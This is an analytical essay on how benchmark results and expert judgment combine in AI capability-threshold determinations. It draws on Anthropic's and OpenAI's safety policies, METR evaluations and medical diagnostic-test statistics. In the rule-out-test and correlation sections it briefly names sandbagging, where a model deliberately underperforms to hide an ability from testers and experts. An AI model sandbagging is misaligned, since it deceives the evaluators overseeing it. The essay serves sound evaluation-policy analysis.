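# Should expert judgment be allowed only to raise an AI capability determination?

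## How tests and judgment combine in a capability determination

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed, in its safety policy, to apply stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny to a model. Typical thresholds concern help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. When a developer trains a new model, it must decide whether the model has crossed each threshold, and its official finding is called a determination. The finding depends partly on tests and partly on the judgment of the experts who interpret them, who sometimes disagree with what the scores suggest. Under an upward-only rule, experts could move a determination toward "crossed" but never toward "not crossed".

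The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how developers usually assess capabilities. They consult specialists about how a harm could come about, then choose tests to match. The least demanding approach compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. A new model that scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks needs little more examination. Otherwise, testers may look for "bottlenecks", skills without which the harm could not happen, and check whether the model supplies them. The most demanding approach simulates a large part of the threat from end to end, with some participants using the model and others working without it. Whatever the approach, someone has to interpret the results, and the Forum expects them to draw on expert judgment as well as scores.

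### A threshold for automated AI research

One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, shows how much is left to interpretation. It formally covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evaluates only AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess and dangerous enough by itself, since faster AI progress would also bring the other threats forward.

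There are two ways to cross the threshold. One is substitution: Anthropic's models could fully replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is acceleration, and it has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest extended rate it has observed, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research. ("Extended" means over at least three model generations.)
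- It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by *g*, a year at "double" the rate multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so *g* is 9 and a year at the doubled rate multiplies effective scale by 81.

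The threshold's current wording is the third since February. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that this could have been read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, when it meant a doubling of progress. The July revision addressed the case where overall progress is steady or slowing but still far faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because other factors might keep offsetting the AI contribution and there could be a strong argument against expecting any further acceleration. In the changelog, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

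The current text still requires a good deal of judgment. Nobody can observe the rate of progress that would have occurred without AI help, so someone has to estimate it. The word "expect" lets Anthropic use a forecast to find that the threshold has been crossed, before any doubling appears in the data. The text does not quantify "significant", "substantially" or "seems likely". The words "fully" and "entire" make substitution hard to establish, while the link between a doubling and automation has to meet only the much lower standard of being "plausible".

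Anthropic's internal experts assess the evidence and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision, and the board normally hears of it afterwards. The two decision-makers are not bound by a fixed score. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from the policy in October 2024, saying that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative for the real level of concern.

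A finding of "crossed" makes the model "highly capable" in the policy's vocabulary. Several commitments depend on that label, though the finding does not by itself halt development or deployment. At least one outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it must match their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. The policy recommends stronger protection across the whole industry, against misuse and theft even by groups backed by top-tier states, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

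### The kinds of evidence

Task benchmarks are the most familiar kind of test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs a prominent one for software and machine learning work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, human experts first attempt most of the tasks while being timed. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks are cleaner than real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work, partly because the employee already knows the project and the model does not.

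An aggregate index merges many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does for public models. An index suits the acceleration half of Anthropic's threshold better than any one benchmark does, because that half concerns a rate of change. Anthropic's internal index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. This was the main measurement in METR's study of the company, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study. The slope of an index doesn't show what caused it, so METR needed other internal material to assess the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible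 interpretations even for the people who saw it.

Developers can also ask their own staff how much faster AI makes them, but the answers are about labor, while the threshold is about progress. Cotra estimates how one converts to the other. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so to double the overall pace on their own, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, very uncertainly, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. On the same simple assumptions, a staff that felt twice as productive would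 be improving algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast, far short of the threshold.

Finally, people who use a model for real work encounter failures that no benchmark includes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a structured version of this. Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

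### Rule-out tests and saturation

Most benchmark evidence is much stronger when a model fails than when it passes. Failing a rule-out test shows that a model lacks a capability, but passing does not show that the model has it. For example, a model that cannot fix a bug that takes a human engineer an hour cannot replace Anthropic's research staff, but a model that can fix it might still be nowhere near replacing them. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments that follow the same logic. A missing skill can be enough to rule out the capability, while a model that has the skill gets precautionary safeguards or harder tests. Even a failure is informative only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, so they have to check that the failure was not caused by refusals, weak prompting or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging.

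A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes a pass on a rule-out test less informative. Suppose every model that has crossed a threshold would pass the test. If one in ten of the models that have not crossed it would also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model has crossed it by ten. If nineteen in twenty would pass, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.05. In both cases a failure would still show that a model has not crossed the threshold, but hardly any new models fail once the test is saturated.

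METR's 2026 time horizon estimates show how imprecise a capability test can be. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test suite has few long tasks, and partly because few people have been timed doing them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks in the suite with an estimated length of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured human times. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

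METR responded with a new set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models keep improving exponentially at some kinds of work but are weaker at work that calls for judgment. It is hard to know how far gains on work that a program can check carry over to work where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models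 did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results like these restore some of the tests' ability to rule out a capability, at least for substitution. A model that cannot design one useful evaluation is unlikely to be able to replace an entire research staff, though METR tested public models and a developer's internal ones may be better. The results do much less to rule out acceleration, since AI could double the pace of research while humans still do the parts that need taste. The scoring is also different here because METR staff decided which designs were useful, so the test result was already an expert opinion before anyone interpreted it.

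### Four rules for combining the two

It helps to treat tests and judgment as separate inputs. The test verdict is what the benchmarks and task evaluations alone would support, which can be below the threshold, inconclusive, or above it. Experts who look at all the evidence may agree with the test verdict or think the truth is lower or higher. In an upgrade, their judgment moves the determination above the test verdict, for instance because they suspect that weak prompting made the model underperform. In a downgrade, it moves the determination below the test verdict, for instance because they attribute a steep rise in an index to extra computing power.

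A developer could adopt any of four rules. Under "tests alone", judgment never changes the result. Under an upward-only rule, judgment can only raise the result, and under a downward-only rule, it can only lower it. Free judgment allows both. The table shows which rules let judgment count for each combination of test result and judgment.

| Test verdict | Judgment: lower | Judgment: agree | Judgment: higher |
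|---|---|---|---|
| **Below** | Nothing to change | Nothing to change | Upward-only; free judgment |
| **Inconclusive** | Downward-only; free judgment | Experts cannot tell either | Upward-only; free judgment |
| **Above** | Downward-only; free judgment | Nothing to change | Nothing to change |

By definition, "tests alone" appears in no cell. Anthropic's policy, as written, is closest to free judgment, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and no clause limits the direction in which they may depart from the scores.

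The question is whether a developer should stop using judgment to lower a determination (the two cells on the left) but keep using it to raise one (the two cells on the right). The choice matters most in the middle row. As the rule-out tests saturate, models stop failing them and leave the top row, but passing those tests is not enough to put a model in the bottom row.

In the middle row, the effect of an upward-only rule also depends on the developer's default. A test verdict can be inconclusive, but a determination has to be "crossed" or "not crossed", so the developer needs a default for inconclusive results. If the default is "not crossed", experts in this row can do everything under an upward-only rule that they could do under free judgment. If the default is the cautious one, "crossed", experts have nothing to raise, and every model with an inconclusive result counts as crossed even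 when all the experts believe it is not.

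## What an upward-only rule does to misses and false alarms

A miss is a finding of "not crossed" for a model that has crossed the threshold, and a false alarm is the opposite error. An upward-only rule produces fewer misses but more false alarms than relying on tests alone. Medical statisticians have studied the same tradeoff for decades in patients who take two diagnostic tests.

Suppose for now that the test verdict is either "above" or "below" the threshold, and that the experts form a separate yes-or-no view. Under an upward-only rule, the determination is "crossed" if the test verdict is "above" or the experts say yes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists three names used in medicine for this way of combining two results: the OR rule, "Any+" and "believe the positive". Under a downward-only rule, the determination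 is "crossed" only if the test verdict is "above" and the experts say yes. In medicine, this is the AND rule, or "believe the negative".

### The formulas

Sensitivity is the share of crossed models that a procedure flags, and specificity is the share of uncrossed models that it clears. Se₁ and Sp₁ are these rates for the tests, and Se₂ and Sp₂ are the rates for the experts' judgment. Suppose also that the tests and the experts err independently. The experts are then equally likely to overlook a crossed model whether the tests caught or missed it, and equally likely to flag an uncrossed model whether the tests flagged or cleared it.

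An upward-only rule misses a model that has crossed the threshold only if the tests and the experts both miss it, which has probability (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂). It clears a model that has not crossed the threshold only if both clear it, which has probability Sp₁ × Sp₂. For a downward-only rule, sensitivity and specificity swap roles.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Upward-only | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |
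| Downward-only | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) uses these formulas to compare ways of testing for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* applies the same formulas to COVID-19 testing. Böttcher and Felder note that independence is a simplifying assumption, since real test results may be correlated.

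### A worked example

Suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, while expert judgment has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85. Suppose also that 100 out of 1,000 models have crossed the threshold.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Share of flagged models that have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Judgment alone | 30 | 135 | 34% |
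| Upward-only | 6 | about 212 | 31% |
| Downward-only | 44 | about 14 | 81% |

Compared with tests alone, the upward-only rule prevents 14 misses and adds about 122 false alarms. It is therefore the better rule only if a miss does more than about 8.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. More than two thirds of the models it flags have not crossed the capability threshold. Its clearances are more reliable, though, since fewer than 1% of the models it clears have crossed, compared with 2.4% with tests alone.

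The figure of 8.7 depends heavily on what share of models have crossed the threshold. If half had, the rule would break even when a miss is about as bad as one false alarm. If only one in a hundred had, a miss would have to be about as bad as 95 false alarms. So the same rule can produce too many false alarms to be worthwhile while models are far from a threshold, but become worthwhile once they are close to it.

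A developer also makes these determinations repeatedly. Over six successive models that have not crossed the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47% with tests alone (1 − 0.90⁶) and 80% under the upward-only rule (1 − 0.765⁶), if each determination is independent. In practice a developer reuses its tests and experts, so a mistake about one model will probably recur with the next. False alarms would then come in runs, and the chance of having none under the upward-only rule would be higher than 20%. The expected number over six models would not change. It is about 0.6 with tests alone and 1.4 under the upward-only rule. A run of false alarms could be better or worse than the same number spread out, because the harm from each one may not stay constant.

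The error rates in this example are invented and would be hard to replace with real ones. Estimating sensitivity requires a set of models known to have crossed the threshold, and whether a model has crossed can stay unsettled even after a close look. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, concludes only that it is "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's threshold. Statistical methods can estimate error rates without a known truth, but they need several results for each case and many cases, and a developer has only a handful of models a year. The example can still show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects.

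### When the tests and the experts make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Experts usually see the scores before they form a view, and weak prompting or sandbagging can hide an ability from both the benchmarks and the people trying out the model. Tests for a disease also tend to miss the same mild cases, because severe cases are easier for every test to detect (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026, *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*). Similarly, benchmarks and experts may both miss a model that is barely over a threshold.

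The formulas need one extra term to allow for this, in a version that goes back to a 1985 paper by the statistician P. M. Vacek. Let c₁ be the covariance between the two verdicts among crossed models, meaning the probability that tests and experts both flag such a model, minus the value that independence would give. Let c₀ be the same quantity for clearing uncrossed models. Then:

- the upward-only rule has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c₁ and a specificity of Sp₁ × Sp₂ + c₀
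- the downward-only rule has a sensitivity of Se₁ × Se₂ + c₁ and a specificity of 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − c₀

With positive correlation, an upward-only rule catches fewer crossed models than the simple formula predicts, but it raises fewer false alarms. The covariance c₁ can be at most the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, and c₀ can be at most the smaller of the two specificities minus their product. In the worked example, those limits are 0.14 and 0.085.

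At the limits, the experts catch nothing that the tests missed, so the upward-only rule leaves all 20 misses. It also raises false alarms from 90 to 135, which makes it worse than tests alone however bad a miss is. Halfway to the limits, the rule gives 13 misses and about 173 false alarms. It is then better than tests alone only if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 8.7 times.

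Whatever the correlation, "believe the positive" can never have a false alarm rate above the sum of the two separate rates, as *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* points out. Here that sum is 25%, or 225 false alarms.

Medical data show how much overlapping errors can matter. Fanshawe and colleagues analyze patients who took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers and had a specificity of 0.90. With independent errors, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive should have raised sensitivity to 0.99. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 0.90, while 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer got a positive result. Ten cancers are too few to say much about sensitivity, but the increase in false alarms is clear.

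In a larger example from Hudak and colleagues, two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper arm bone, each appear in about a third of cases. If the signs were independent, at least one would appear in 58% of cases, but the estimate that allows for correlation is 41%. Their contrasting example combines a clinical scoring rule for strep throat with a rapid antigen test. These are different kinds of evidence and their errors hardly overlap, so the two estimates of combined sensitivity are almost the same (97% and 96%).

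This suggests that an upgrade to a capability determination is most useful when the experts know something the benchmarks do not measure, for instance from months of using the model in their own research. Having experts mainly reread the scores is more like repeating the stool test.

The nearest medical parallel to combining tests with experts is probably combining an algorithm with a radiologist. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies breast cancer screening in which an AI system reads each mammogram first. In the "rule-in" arrangement, the clinic calls back every patient the AI system flags and leaves the rest to the radiologist. The paper proves that this works better when the two readers agree less about patients with cancer and more about patients without it, and data from three mammography collections fit the theory.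 Similarly, an upward-only rule works best when the experts catch the models over the threshold that the tests miss, but raise false alarms on the same models as the tests. In the extreme case, the worked example would have no misses and 135 false alarms, and the rule would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What the costs imply

The break-even figures above all follow from a general rule about when to act under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed, given all the evidence. A finding of "crossed" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). A finding of "not crossed" has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). The first is smaller when

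*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

For example, if a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the developer should declare "crossed" whenever the probability exceeds 5%. Böttcher and Felder derive the same threshold for treating a patient. They connect it to work by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980, and find related reasoning in an 1884 article by C. S. Peirce on the value of tornado forecasts.

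The harm attributed to a miss should be only the extra harm compared with a correct finding of "crossed", which may be much less than the total harm. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected cancer counts as 95 units of harm, a detected one as 15, and an unnecessary intervention as 5. Detection prevents only 80 units, so the risk threshold for intervening is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Likewise, if a finding of "crossed" for an AI model led only to an external review, the harm from a miss would be only what the review would have prevented, however dangerous the capability.

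The worked example sorts the 1,000 models into four groups. The developer should declare a whole group "crossed" if one miss is worse than the number of false alarms in the last column.

| Tests | Experts | Crossed | Uncrossed | Probability of having crossed | Declare "crossed" if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Yes | 56 | 13.5 | 81% | 0.24 |
| Above | No | 24 | 76.5 | 24% | 3.2 |
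| Below | Yes | 14 | 121.5 | 10% | 8.7 |
| Below | No | 6 | 688.5 | 0.9% | 115 |

An upward-only rule combines a ban on downgrades with permission to upgrade. The ban on downgrades (second row of the table) is worth having if a miss is more than 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The permission to upgrade (third row) is worth having only if a miss is more than 8.7 times as bad. Between those two values, the developer should forbid both upgrades and downgrades and go by the tests alone.

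That order depends on the tests being more accurate than the experts. If their error rates were swapped, upgrades would be worthwhile from 3.2 and the ban on downgrades only from 8.7. Between those values, the developer should follow the experts. So the case for banning downgrades gets weaker as the tests get worse relative to the experts.

As the bottom row shows, arguing that a miss would be catastrophic supports the upward-only rule only up to a point. If a miss were a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the developer should declare "crossed" at any probability above 0.1%. Even the models that both the tests and the experts would clear have a probability of 0.9%, so the developer should declare every model "crossed" without looking at the evidence. In this example, the upward-only rule is the best choice when a miss is between 8.7 and 115 times as bad as a false alarm. Böttcher and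 Felder find something similar in all three of their medical applications, where the best way to combine tests depends jointly on the probability of disease and on the costs.

Developers can also reduce the number of false alarms added per miss prevented by setting a higher bar for upgrades. Suppose the experts flagged a model only when they were nearly sure, and so flagged 40% of models that had crossed the threshold and 4% of those that had not, instead of 70% and 15%. The upward-only rule would then give 12 misses and about 122 false alarms. It would prevent fewer misses than before, but would add only about four false alarms for each miss prevented.

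### Why weighing the evidence does at least as well

The alternative to a fixed rule is to weight each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up for models that have crossed than for models that haven't. In the example, a test verdict of "above" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, and a "no" from the experts has one of 0.30/0.85, or about 0.35. The odds that a model has crossed start at 1 to 9. If the errors are independent, multiplying these odds by both ratios gives about 0.31, which is the 24% probability in the table. If the errors are not independent, the developer needs the likelihood ratio for the two results together. The developer then compares the probability with the threshold implied by how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

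Weighing cannot do worse than an upward-only rule, provided the likelihood ratios and the relative harm assigned to misses and false alarms are right. When that relative harm favors the upward-only rule, as it does between 8.7 and 115 in the example, weighing leads to the same determinations. When it favors a different rule, weighing follows that one instead. More generally, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, shows that for any rate of false alarms a developer will accept, no procedure has fewer misses than one that flags the models with the highest likelihood ratios.

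When the benchmark and the experts each give only a yes or no, the advantage of weighing both is limited to choosing the rule that suits how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The advantage grows when evidence comes in degrees. Suppose a model scores just above the line on a benchmark, a result twice as likely if it has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. The experts have spent weeks watching it fail at the work it would have to take over, and those failures are 50 times as likely if it hasn't crossed. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the odds that it has crossed are then 1/9 × 2 × 1/50, or 1 to 225. The developer should clear this model even if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. An upward-only rule forces the developer to declare "crossed", because it treats a marginal pass the same as an overwhelming one and ignores a "no" from the experts in either case.

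All of this assumes that expert judgment is honest and calibrated. Experts are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the models they give a 10% chance of having crossed have crossed. If they say 1% when the truth is 10%, a developer with a threshold of 5% will clear models that it should flag. The greater harm of misses doesn't by itself justify an upward-only rule, because weighing already accounts for it by lowering the threshold. The rule needs a further premise, most plausibly that judgment is biased toward "not crossed".

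### What happens when the tests saturate

So far every test verdict has been "above" or "below". But as rule-out tests saturate, almost every new model passes them, and the effect of an upward-only rule then depends entirely on what a pass means.

One option is to count a pass as "above". Suppose every crossed model passes, and the share of uncrossed models that also pass rises over time from 10% to 50% and then to 95%. With the same experts as before, the upward-only rule never misses a crossed model, but its false alarms rise from about 212 to 518 and then to 862. When every model passes, the tests have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and so does the rule as a whole. It declares all 1,000 models "crossed", including the 900 that are not. The experts cannot change this result, because there are no models left to upgrade and the rule forbids downgrades.

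As a result, the ban adds more false alarms for each miss it prevents. At full saturation, letting the experts decide would give 30 misses and 135 false alarms, while the ban gives no misses and 900 false alarms. The ban is better only if a miss is more than 25.5 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 3.2 times when the tests still worked.

The other option is to count a pass as "inconclusive". If the default for inconclusive results is "not crossed", judgment decides everything, because no model has a verdict of "above" that the rule would stop experts from lowering. The result is 30 misses and 135 false alarms, the same as if the developer had no tests and no rule. This option also gives no protection against biased experts, since those who want a model cleared can simply decline to upgrade it. If the default is "crossed", the outcome is the same as when a pass counts as "above".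 Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medicine, called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. It makes sense when the first test settles most cases, but a saturated test leaves almost all of them inconclusive.

Weighing evidence by likelihood ratio handles the transition more smoothly. As a test saturates, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls toward 1, so the test gradually loses influence without anyone having to reclassify its results. But the experts gain that influence, so weighing is just as exposed to their biases once the test has saturated.

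Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, a model crossed the company's threshold for AI research if it could take over the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Benchmarks alone could rule this out only if a model scored below certain levels, which Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached", according to its system card. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job, and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* likewise says that most of the autonomy evaluations had saturated, which left the survey as the main basis for the determination.

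An upward-only rule that counted those scores as "above" would have forced Anthropic to declare the model "crossed", over the objections of all 16 respondents. If the rule had counted them as "inconclusive" and defaulted to "not crossed", it would have changed nothing. A developer could therefore reach either finding and still comply, unless the rule specifies in advance how to count a pass on a saturated test and which determination follows an inconclusive verdict.

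## What "cannot rule out" assumes about the burden of proof

Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 even though the model's benchmark scores could no longer rule the capability out. In several other cases in 2025 and 2026, developers with inconclusive tests applied stronger safeguards instead. They reasoned that earlier models lacked a dangerous capability because those models had fallen short on certain tests. The new model did not fall short, so the developer could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and treated it as if it had.

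### Belief and action

That conclusion needs another premise, because a pass on a saturated rule-out test hardly changes the odds. Suppose that before seeing a model's results, experts think there is a 10% chance it has crossed the threshold. If every model that has crossed passes the test, and so do 95% of those that haven't, a pass raises the chance to about 10.5%. The developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed, but should still think it unlikely.

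Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because no set of tests can reduce the probability that a model has crossed the capability threshold to zero. In practice, the phrase has to mean that this probability is not low enough, and how low is low enough depends on what the developer would do in response. How bad each kind of error would be should affect which safeguards the developer applies at a given probability, but not its estimate of that probability. A developer that considers a miss as bad as 19 false alarms should apply the safeguards at any probability above 5%. At 10.5%, it should apply them while believing that the odds are more than eight to one against the model having crossed the threshold.

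The phrase "treat as" joins the two answers. It is coherent, just as people who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded although they know that many are not. But a developer that uses the phrase says only how it will act. A developer that puts the probability at 6% and one that puts it at 90% could publish the same sentence, and outsiders could not tell which was which.

"Cannot rule out" also assigns a burden of proof. In a trial, the side with the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to win. A cautious default puts the burden on whoever claims that a model has not crossed the capability threshold. It doesn't set the standard, so the developer still has to say what evidence would be strong enough.

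### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key evaluations. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

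Anthropic called the step precautionary, though its policy at the time already placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model had not crossed a threshold. As Anthropic summarized it, the higher standard applied to models that had reached a threshold and to models it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had determined that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. It also left Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with Opus 4, under the older ASL-2 protections because its improvements were more modest.

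Some of the reasons for applying stronger protections to Opus 4 would have held almost regardless of how likely it was that the model had crossed the capability threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next, most advanced model under those protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections to be ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

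A false alarm would have had little effect on most users. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and it offered exemptions to vetted organizations. The security measures were more extensive, with over 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow down anyone trying to steal the model.

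Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. The announcement did not name a test result that would be enough for that conclusion. Its condition for removing the protections was also looser than the policy's condition for not requiring them. A model just under the threshold has "not surpassed" it but is not "sufficiently far below" it either, so the policy would have required ASL-3 for a model that met the announced condition for removing it.

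Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protections, ASL-4, as its policy required before it could release any model under ASL-3. A cautious default always needs a stopping point like this. Otherwise, a developer that could rule nothing out would have to apply the protections for every level it had defined, including protections it had not yet built.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The protections were the same on the day of release, but the conditions for removing them later differed. After a finding of "crossed", Anthropic would have had to admit a mistake, whereas after a provisional activation it would only have had to finish its evaluation.

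### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI has used the same reasoning repeatedly. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold and a more severe "Critical" threshold in each of several areas. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

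The evidence was mixed. The model scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. But it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent a few hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

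OpenAI's explanation relied more on the trend than on any of these results. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the company wrote that a series of recent improvements could move a model across the threshold even if each looked minor by itself. This is a good argument against relying only on comparisons with an older model that the developer considers safe, which is the least demanding approach the Frontier Model Forum describes. If each model is only slightly better than the last, every comparison may look reassuring while the total change is large. OpenAI's argument is weaker as support for a particular designation, because it does not identify which improvement crosses the threshold.

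A member of OpenAI's staff, quoted in Fortune (2025), defended the decision by saying that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons, recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's practice of classifying a system as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI did this again with GPT-5, a month after ChatGPT agent, and explained it in nearly the same words. When it explained the ChatGPT agent designation, OpenAI did not name any result that would have reversed it.

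OpenAI's reasoning was more explicit in February 2026, when it first designated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required proficiency in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each benchmark, a score meant to give early warning.

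Passing all three benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the hacking puzzles follow scripted attack paths, the consistency benchmark covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. Earlier models had missed at least one of the canary thresholds, and OpenAI had not treated them as High after also considering other evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all the thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High because the company could no longer rule out that the model met the definition.

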